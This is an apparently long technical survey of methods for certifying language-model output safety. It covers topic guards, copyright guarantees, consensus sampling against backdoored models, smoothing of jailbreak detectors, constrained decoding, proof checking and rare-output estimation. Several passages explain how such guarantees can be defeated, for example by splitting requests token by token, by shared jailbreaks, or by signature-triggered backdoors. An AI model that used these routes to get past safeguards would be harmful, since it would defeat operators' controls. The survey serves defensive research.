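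Bounding the whole set is more realistic for very short answers. Because the guide ignores the prompt, a tester can use one set of samples from it for every prompt. If three million samples contain no unwanted three-token answer, $G(F_3)$ is at most one in a million with 95% confidence. With $k = 1$ and $T = 1$, the system then gives an unwanted three-token answer with probability at most 8 in a million, whatever the prompt. For 50 tokens and $k = 4$, the tester would need about 5 × 10⁶⁰ samples with no unwanted answer just to bring the bound down to 1.

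### Tests on Shakespeare, computing news and medicine

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects.

| Permitted subject | Large model | Size of guide | Main off-topic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible translation |
| Computing news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | Newsgroup posts on other topics |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | General-knowledge questions and answers |

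The researchers first chose $k$ so that VALID rejected 10% of the permitted texts. In all three tests, 95% of the off-topic texts then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, the bound for a typical off-topic answer was about 10²⁴ times lower than the large model's probability of giving the same answer to an ordinary prompt. To keep the bound for every off-topic answer on the medical list at or below 10⁻⁵, VALID had to reject 15% of the permitted answers. In the computing news test, some repetitive nonsense was very likely under both models, so they replaced the highest likelihoods with the 99.99th percentile, which leaves the worst strings out of the certificate.

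Those texts came from existing datasets, and answers written by the large model itself seem harder to separate. With one try, an answer passes exactly when its probability under the large model is no higher than its bound. The published medical figures therefore imply that more than half of the generated off-topic answers would pass if VALID rejected only 1% of permitted answers, and more than a tenth would pass if it rejected 10%. The off-topic questions were ordinary ones, without any attack.

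How much usefulness the model loses under VALID depends on how closely the questions resemble the guide's training data. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, the large model alone scored 73.4%. To test VALID, the researchers counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option and VALID accepted the benchmark's written answer. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ on the probability of each off-topic answer, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. On medical questions from the general benchmark MMLU, the score was 37.1% even with a limit of 1, which in itself guarantees nothing. The guide had learned from PubMedQA and gave low probabilities to many correct answers written in a different style.

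Allowing five tries instead of one roughly halved the share of permitted questions that VALID declined, while loosening the bound only fivefold. If each try had an independent 15% chance of rejection, all five would fail on fewer than one question in 10,000. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that VALID rejects nearly every answer to certain questions.

The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so it also can't check whether an answer fits the question. "Once a year" is a sensible reply from a tax chatbot when a user asks when a tax report is due, but not when the user asks how often to shower. The guide may fail to distinguish good medical advice from a similar sentence with the opposite meaning. VALID can keep a chatbot on its subject, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are true or safe.

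### The copyright guarantee behind VALID

VALID adapts a method that Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, designed to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. For each work $C$, they compare the model $p$ with a "safe" model trained without access to $C$. The model is $k$-near access-free if, for every work, prompt and answer,

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

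Here $k$ is a total for the whole answer, not a rate per token. Summing both sides over all texts that closely resemble $C$ shows that the model produces such a text at most $2^k$ times as often as the safe model does. This bound is useful because a model that has never seen a given novel is extremely unlikely to write anything close to a page of it. The set of off-topic texts is far larger, and no similar argument shows that its total probability is tiny.

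To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each work appears in only one half, then train a model on each half. One of their algorithms gives every answer a probability proportional to the smaller of its probabilities under the two models. Suppose each model outputs its own memorised text half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. Each memorised text has probability zero under the other model, so the combined model never outputs either text.

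VALID derives directly from another of their algorithms, which draws answers from an ordinary model until one has a log ratio of at most $k$ to both half-data models. This bounds an answer's probability by $2^k/\nu$ times its probability under the safe model, where $\nu$ is the chance that a single draw passes. VALID allows at most $T$ tries, so its bound contains $T$ instead of $1/\nu$.

Unlike VALID's guide, the safe model takes the prompt as input. If a user writes "print the following text" and pastes in a chapter, the safe model will print it too, and the inequality still holds. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable, comparing it to pasting the chapter into a word processor. But it would seriously weaken a ban on off-topic answers, because an attacker could write a prompt that makes an off-topic answer more probable under the reference model as well.

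In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proved that near access-free models can still let users copy training data word for word. In one construction, a prompt that contains only a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, makes the model reproduce the work. In another, a fixed series of prompts extracts $k$ bits of the training data at a time. Cohen instead proposes guaranteeing that a user who would be very unlikely to copy a work with a model trained without it is also unlikely to copy it with the real model.

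Splitting a request into pieces could weaken VALID's protection too. In the 50-token example, the bound on the whole text is $2^{-100}$. If an attacker asks for one token at a time and the guide still gives each a probability of $2^{-6}$, the bound on each reply is $2^4 \times 2^{-6}$, or one in four. The theorem would then not rule out the attacker collecting the whole text in about 200 requests.

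*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the copyright idea during generation, which avoids discarding finished answers. At each token, it mixes the predictions of an ordinary model with those of a safe model trained on openly licensed text. A budget limits how far the mixture can move from the safe model, and any unused budget carries over to later tokens. On excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, the method removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the ordinary and safe models. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and an ordinary one of 70 billion, generation used only about 1.1 times the usual resources.

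Their main guarantee limits the average log ratio between the mixture and the safe model, called the KL divergence. Because this is an average, it allows occasional large departures. If the safe model writes a certain text with probability $2^{-100}$, a KL limit of 9 bits still permits a model that writes this text 9% of the time. A limit of 9 bits on every answer's log ratio would keep the probability to at most $2^{-91}$. He and colleagues also give a version of their guarantee that limits the log ratio for every answer.

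### Agreement among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the single trusted model with a group in which some members may be malicious. Suppose there are three models and at least two are safe, but we don't know which. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes that answer's probability under each of the three. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two smallest probabilities divided by the average of all three. After $R$ rejections, it abstains.

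If a harmful answer has probability 0.3 under a malicious model and one in a million under the other two, the algorithm accepts it only about once in every 100,000 times it comes up. Kalai and colleagues prove that, on any prompt, the violation rate is at most $R$ times the average rate of the two safest models. This holds for every set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define the set. The bound protects well against a backdoor in one of the three models. But it depends on how the two safest models behave on the same prompt, so a jailbreak that works on all three can still succeed.

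The models' probability distributions also have to overlap enough for the algorithm to produce an answer. If those of the two safe models overlap by at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most $0.9^R$. For long answers, however, the overlap between ordinary language models can be so small that the algorithm almost always abstains. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned one of those pictures, and it abstained on 11 prompts with one round and on none with four. This was an easy case, because the malicious source assigned its own pictures a probability of 1.

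A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes a system that keeps the rejected answers and their scores. In one version, if every round fails, the system flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the best-scoring rejected answers. It can abstain less often only by giving up some worst-case protection, because Kalai and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on theirs in both respects.

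### Randomized smoothing covers only small edits

Randomized smoothing, a technique first developed for image classifiers, can prove that small changes to a particular input won't change how it is classified. Chen and colleagues apply it to detectors that flag harmful prompts. One version makes many copies of a prompt and blanks out each token in each copy with probability $\beta$. The prompt's score is the share of copies that the detector flags, and the method treats the prompt as harmful if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$.

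Suppose an attacker changes $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, all the changed positions are blank, and the original and altered prompts look identical. In the worst case, the detector misses every other copy of the altered prompt. If the original prompt has a score of $p$, the altered one therefore has a score of at least

$$p - (1 - \beta^d).$$

The experiments on changes anywhere in the prompt used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau$ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Even with a score of 1, this formula can certify at most four changed tokens, because $0.1^4$ is above $\tau$ and $0.1^5$ is below it. The score must also be estimated from samples. If the detector flags all of a million copies, the true score is at least 1 − 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence, which is enough to certify four changes. With 10,000 copies, the true score could be 100 times further below 1, so the formula certifies only three. Chen and colleagues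 used a million samples for each harmful prompt.

For a detector based on GPT-4o, with random replacement tokens instead of blanks, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens. In another test, which added padding after the prompt and used a higher $\beta$, the certificates for a detector based on Llama 3 8B covered 6.41 changes within the randomised region. These results depend on the low threshold, since raising it to 0.1 in six representative cases reduced the average number of certified changes to zero.

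Part of the limit comes from language, since changing a few words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Chen and colleagues estimated that their harmful prompts could withstand an average of only 2.12 arbitrary token changes before they might become harmless. But an attacker can rewrite the whole request without changing its meaning, and a certificate for the original wording doesn't cover the new one.

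## Restricting or checking each output

VALID needs a trained guide model because no program can decide exactly which answers are off-topic. Some other specifications can be checked exactly, such as whether a text is valid JSON, a common data format, or whether every step of a formal proof follows the rules of logic. For these, a developer can make the rate exactly 1 on every prompt by blocking invalid tokens during generation or returning only outputs that pass a check.

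### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, a program called an incremental parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens after which a valid output is still possible. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest to sum to one. If $s$ is the text so far and $m(sv)$ is 1 when some continuation of $sv$ is valid and 0 otherwise, the next token $v$ has probability

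$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{P(v \mid s)\, m(sv)}{\sum_u P(u \mid s)\, m(su)}.$$

The model can choose the end token only after a complete valid output, so every output it finishes is valid, even if an attacker wrote the prompt. An output that hits the length limit can still be incomplete. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that the method needs the model's next-token probabilities. BEAVER also needs them.

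Masking adds little computation to generation, but it changes the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. Suppose a form accepts only two destinations, New Zealand and South Sudan. The model starts with "South" 60% of the time and follows it with "Africa" 95% of the time and "Sudan" 5%. It starts with "New" 40% of the time and follows it with "Zealand" 90% of the time and "Caledonia" 10%.

| Output | Model's own probability | With masking | Model's own distribution, valid outputs only |
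|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| South Sudan | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| New Zealand | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| New Caledonia | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The model gives New Zealand 12 times the probability of South Sudan, yet masking makes South Sudan the more common answer. The mask allows both "New" and "South" as the first word because each can lead to a valid output. Once the model has written "South", the mask allows only "Sudan".

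Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with the language model Mixtral in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the model often started with 0 and then had to write 00000. Masking ensured that every string met one specification, the grammar, but cut the share that met another, the user's request, by two thirds.

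### Correcting the distortion

To get the last column of the table, the decoder would have to replace $m(sv)$ in the formula with $c(sv)$, the probability that the model would reach a valid output if it continued freely from $sv$. In the example, $c$ is 0.05 for "South" and 0.9 for "New", so their weights as first words are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which are in the right proportions. But computing $c$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and there are far too many of them at realistic lengths.

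Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns $c$ from its own samples. It starts with plain masking, which in effect assumes that $c$ is 1 wherever a valid output is possible. If the first sample is "South Sudan", the algorithm records that 95% of the probability after "South" was invalid and lowers its estimate for "South" to 0.05. The next sample then has only a 7% chance of starting with "South". Park and colleagues proved that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows.

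ASAp can converge very slowly. In tests on 36 problems with the model Mistral-7B, the distribution had barely improved on some problems after 2,000 samples each. On one programming problem, ASAp gave a correct solution in 1,588 of the 2,000 samples and plain masking in 12, but on another, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times.

A faster approach is to learn the correction in advance. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, let the model write 1,000 unrestricted outputs for each grammar and record which are valid. They then train a small network to predict $c$ from the candidate token and the parser's current state. Its predictions only reweight tokens that the mask already allows, so a bad prediction can't produce an invalid output. On average, the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the ideal one was four to five times lower than with plain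 masking. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The network has to be retrained for each new grammar or model.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies sequential Monte Carlo methods to this problem. These methods build many answers in parallel and give each one a weight. At every step, the program multiplies each answer's weight by the share of the probability that the mask did not remove. If 100 answers to the form are in progress, about 60 become "South Sudan" with a weight of 0.05 each, and about 40 become "New Zealand" with a weight of 0.9 each. The total weights are 3 and 36, which again gives 8% and 92%. From time to time, the program drops answers with low weights and copies those with high weights, much like the weighted-ensemble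 method for rare outputs.

The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run for every possible token, such as executing half-written code on a test case. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on data-science code, database queries, planning goals and molecule design. Small open models with this method did better than models more than eight times their size. The method also beat those that check only finished answers, while using a fifth to a tenth as many parallel answers. It still has to generate several answers to get one, and the distribution becomes exact only as their number grows.

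### Generate and check

Masking requires a program that can determine whether a partial output has any valid continuation. This is easy for a grammar, but for a mathematical proof, the program would have to determine before the first token whether the theorem has a proof at all. Checking a finished proof is much easier, so the alternative is to let the model write without restriction and return only what a checker accepts.

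Suppose the model meets the specification with probability $p$ on a given prompt, and the checker accepts every output that does. One try fails with probability $1-p$, and $T$ independent tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^T$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

| Success rate per try | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
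| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 693,147 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

For small $p$, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about $3/p$ tries, by the same arithmetic as the $3/n$ rule for clean samples. The formula holds for a single prompt but not for an average over prompts, because extra tries don't help on prompts where the model always fails, such as model B's bad prompts in the first section.

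A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification. With a sound checker, every returned output meets the specification, even if the model is unreliable or backdoored or the prompt comes from an attacker. The value of $p$, whether it is one half or one in a million, affects only how long the user waits and how often the system gives up. A judge that can err doesn't guarantee correct outputs, because if good outputs are rare enough, most of the ones it accepts may be bad.

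### Machine-checked mathematics

Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, has a sound checker for a demanding specification. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of its arguments.

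The communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day without having to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. Finding the proof had taken about six weeks, but one independent checker accepted it in just over three minutes and another in about 28 minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The formula for $T$ independent tries doesn't describe this search, because Alpöge steered it and each attempt built on earlier ones. The argument about correctness still applies.

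Readers must still trust the checker and the statement. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, but a bug in one kernel is unlikely to recur in a kernel written separately in another language. The communities therefore ran several checkers. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

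A file can also pass every check and still prove the wrong thing if its author miswrote the theorem or added an extra assumption. People can read the theorem's statement, even though they can't read all 17 million lines. The verifiers confirmed that the proof adds no unproven assumptions and that its statement matches the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project in which people wrote that definition, before the proof existed.

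### Models that prove each answer

A Lean proof is a single document, whereas in an interactive proof a verifier questions a prover before deciding whether to accept a claim. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train language models to act as the prover for their own answers.

The verifier $V$ is an ordinary program that people write and analyse by hand. It has soundness error $\sigma$ if, for every question $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every prover,

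$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ as the answer to } x] \le \sigma.$$

The prover may have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the verifier works. The probability comes from random choices during the exchange, such as the verifier's choice of questions. If a system tries up to $T$ times until the verifier accepts, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most $T\sigma$.

A second number, $\beta$, is the probability that the model gets the verifier to accept its answer and proof for a question drawn from a distribution $D$. At most $\sigma$ of this can come from wrong answers, so the model answers questions from $D$ correctly with probability at least $\beta - \sigma$. If $D$ changes, the model may prove fewer of its answers, but the limit on accepting wrong ones stays the same.

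Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. To prove that the answer for 30 and 42 is 6, the model also outputs the integers 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer has no valid proof, so the soundness error is zero.

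They trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With the second kind of training, the verifier rejected more than a third of all answers even though they were correct, because the model couldn't prove them. Showing the model intermediate steps of the calculation during training prevented most of these rejections. The task serves only to demonstrate the method, since any computer can find a greatest common divisor directly. Each model learned only one task, with one verifier. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve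 with a reasonable amount of memory, but the problem must have a precise definition of a correct answer.

### When the specification misses the point

An output in a valid format can still be false. A mask can force a medical record to contain a dose in milligrams, but the dose may be wrong. A mask can also hide a mistake. In the travel example, the model would have written "South Africa" without the mask, the form would have rejected it, and someone would have noticed the problem. With the mask, the model writes "South Sudan" and the form accepts it.

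Formal specifications can express much more than a format, but they can also fail to capture what their writers intended. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a verifier will correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

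In work on verified code, a model writes a program along with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Recent results show that errors in these specifications are common. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) inspected a random selection of successful outputs in three verification languages. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. Models sometimes satisfied the weak specifications with trivial solutions.

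Hand-curated specifications have similar problems. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found that 16 of 188 reference specifications in a Lean benchmark, or 8.5%, did not match the intended meaning. An audit of another set of Lean problems, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), found 80 flawed reference specifications. Of these, 48 came from pitfalls in writing Lean and 21 from misreading the task description. The most common pitfall was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list has any items, the result is the largest" becomes "the list has items and the result is the largest". No program can satisfy the second version for an empty list, so the error blocks correct programs instead of letting bad ones through, as a specification that is too weak would.

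Models can write specifications too. *Certified Program Synthesis* reports that its specification generator matched the intended meaning in 97.4% of cases. But a model that writes both the specification and the program can leave the same requirement out of both, and verification will not reveal the omission. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores models on 400 problems in four programming languages, checking both whether the specification covers the stated requirements and whether the verifier accepts the code.

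Running a specification on concrete examples can catch such errors by showing whether it accepts right results and rejects wrong ones. In *Certified Program Synthesis*, random tests caught only two of the seven errors that a language-model judge had missed. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because mathematicians had agreed on its meaning long before anyone wrote it in Lean. New software usually needs a new specification, which few people will read.

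Most requirements on open text have no formal specification. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) lists toxicity, sentiment and topic as properties that are hard to capture in formal language. A developer can replace such a requirement with a narrower one that a program can decide. For example, a filter can block every answer that contains one of the 3,294 Enron email addresses from BEAVER's privacy test, which reduces the rate of exact matches to zero on every prompt. The filter would still miss an answer that writes out "at" and "dot" in an address.

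## Proofs and estimates derived from a network's weights

Masks and proof checkers guarantee something about a model's outputs without any knowledge of how the model works. Another approach is to analyze the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the weights determine every next-token probability, analyzing them could support a claim about a vast number of prompts without running the model on each one. So far researchers have done this only for small networks, using proofs in some cases and estimates in others.

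### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could test them all and compare the true accuracy with the accuracy a shorter proof established. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

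Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the weights and a mathematical argument, written once, that this number never exceeds the true accuracy for any network of this design. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. The result is a lower bound on the average rate of correct answers when all inputs are equally likely and the network always chooses its highest-scoring answer. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

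The longest proof runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations, and each additional number in the input would multiply the work by more than 64.

A shorter proof requires some understanding of how the network finds its answer. The researchers used mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. These networks have a single attention head, which divides its attention among the four numbers. A number's share grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The head then raises each number's output score in proportion to the attention it gets. This copying step is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such small numbers.

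This structure makes most of the tests unnecessary. Take the input 12, 25, 40, 3 and compare the correct answer, 40, with some wrong answer $w$. Let $a_i$ be the attention that number $i$ receives before the shares are scaled to sum to one, and let $o_i$ be the amount by which copying number $i$ favours $w$ over 40. The last number also affects the scores directly, by an amount $u$. Leaving aside the order of the numbers, the network prefers $w$ when

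$$\frac{\sum_i a_i o_i}{\sum_i a_i} + u > 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \sum_i a_i (o_i + u) > 0.$$

Each number adds its own term to the second sum, so the sum for 12, 25, 40, 3 is the average of the sums for 12, 12, 40, 3 and 25, 25, 40, 3. If the network answers both inputs correctly, both sums are negative for every $w$, and so is their average. A proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. The order of the numbers slightly affects the scores, and the proof assumes the worst order.

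This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and still proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size regardless of input length, so the reduction is larger for longer inputs.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Besides the two described so far, they tried 100 variants that avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

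| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without splitting off averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the matrices behind the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The proofs that take less compute bound different parts of the network separately and add up the worst cases, even if those worst cases never occur together. Suppose one part contributes −10 when the largest number is 40 and +10 when it is 50, while another contributes between 9 and 11 in the first case and between −11 and −9 in the second. The true total is never below −1, but adding the two separate minimums gives −21. A better method splits the second part into its average for each largest number, which is 10 or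 −10, and a remainder between −1 and 1. The first part and the average always cancel, so the proof gives the correct lower bound of −1. Without this step, the proven accuracy fell by half.

The proofs also test how well the researchers understood the network. Some assume that the attention a number receives depends only on its size, and bound the error this causes. In the attention scores, this dependence on size was about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern. In networks where it dominated even more, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds.

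Random sampling, however, still measures accuracy better than these proofs do. If a network answers all 300 randomly sampled inputs correctly, its accuracy is above 99% with 95% confidence. The second proof in the table has no risk of an unlucky sample, but it allows an error rate of almost 5%.

### Small errors that add up

The gap between a proof's bound and the true accuracy is likely to widen in larger networks. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix behind the attention scores separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but they could not explain how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the proven accuracy was practically zero.

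If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 all have the same sign, they add up to 100, but if their signs are random, the total is typically around 1. A proof must allow for a total of 100 unless it includes an explanation of why the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists. The problem appeared even in their own very simple networks, which have a single layer and lack the blocks of ReLU-like nodes that ordinary language models have between attention layers.

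Making a narrower claim can limit these errors. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from an observation about a transformer's attention on one input, such as which few positions receive the most attention, and try to prove that it still holds under a bounded set of small changes to that input. Like randomized smoothing, this covers only inputs near the original and gives no rate over a prompt distribution.

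Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that treat unexplained errors as random. These estimates could stay accurate in much larger networks, but they would not be proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has made such estimates its main line of research.

### Which random prompts trigger a rare token

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by the ARC researchers Wu and Hilton (2025), compares several ways of estimating the probability that a random prompt makes a transformer choose a particular next token, when this rarely happens. The transformers had one, two and four layers and ran at temperature zero, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

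The prompts came from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, pieces of Python code, Spanish words, and capital letters after "He screamed:". Each prompt token was drawn independently, so most of the prompts were gibberish. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² prompts, or about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token at the lower limit would turn up only about four times in that many runs, so its measured probability is a rough estimate.

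The tested methods could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. In that many runs, direct sampling would find even the most common of these tokens less than once on average.

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to prompts instead of answers. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling makes a token more likely to appear in the prompt if it tends to raise the target's score. It estimates this effect from the gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the input. It treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations of tokens. For example, if the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens of the prompt match, no single token raises the score more than the others on its own. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can find such combinations because it scores whole prompts. It changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change,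 favouring prompts with a high score for the target.

The other two methods don't need any prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton call this approach activation extrapolation because it extends a pattern in the network's internal values, or activations, to cases outside the sample.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the network's last internal state for each random prompt and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability of the target output is the share of these artificial states that would produce it. Suppose the target requires both an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each of which occurs once in 10,000 prompts. The sample will contain about six or seven of each, which gives around 43 successful combinations out of 4.3 billion, or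 1 in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

Gaussian Logit Difference, the simplest of the four methods, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. It then extrapolates to estimate how often the target would have the highest score.

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $q$:

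$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Both importance-sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference barely improved on giving the same estimate for every token. The gradient version of importance sampling did better on the smaller models, and the Metropolis–Hastings version did better on the larger ones.

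Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer couldn't make this adjustment for events too rare to measure, so the developer's estimates would probably be less accurate than the ones Wu and Hilton scored.

Wu and Hilton want methods that work without an example of the failure, because finding one may be infeasible. They illustrate this with the hash function SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would find no examples and estimate the probability of that output as zero. Treating the bits as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

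Such methods might also allow a new kind of training, in which a developer adjusts a model's weights to lower the estimated probability of a failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, where developers search for prompts that cause failures and train on them. With activation extrapolation, training could begin before anyone had found such a prompt.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition still depends on the internal states that random prompts produce. Those states would give little sign of a backdoor that only a valid signature triggers. In later work, ARC therefore tries to calculate the estimate from the weights.

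### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how much it could help to understand a network's structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one prompt in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸ prompts to find one, but about three million are enough to estimate each condition's probability roughly and multiply the three.

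The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. As with Butler and Finelli's three versions of a program, testing can't realistically confirm independence, so the evidence has to come from analyzing the network.

ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that such an analysis can always do at least as well as sampling. It considers a network $M$ with weights $\theta$ whose input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, both random. The goal is to estimate the average output over $x$ for a given $c$. According to the principle, every network design has an estimator $G$ that works for all possible weights, provided that it receives a suitable explanation $\pi$ of those weights. The explanation can be at most a fixed multiple of the length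 of the weights, and it doesn't have to make sense to a person. For every error tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator must meet three requirements:

1. It takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

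3. It is "mechanistic".

The random context $c$ prevents a trivial solution. If the question were always the same, the explanation could just contain the answer, but a short explanation can't list the answers for every possible $c$.

Ordinary sampling already meets the first two requirements, so the principle is substantive only because of the third, that the estimator be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes $n$-bit inputs, and the explanation suggests only that the average output is 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return only $100/2^n$, because it has no structural reason to expect an output of 1 on the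 other inputs. If the output is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator would need that explanation to return 1.

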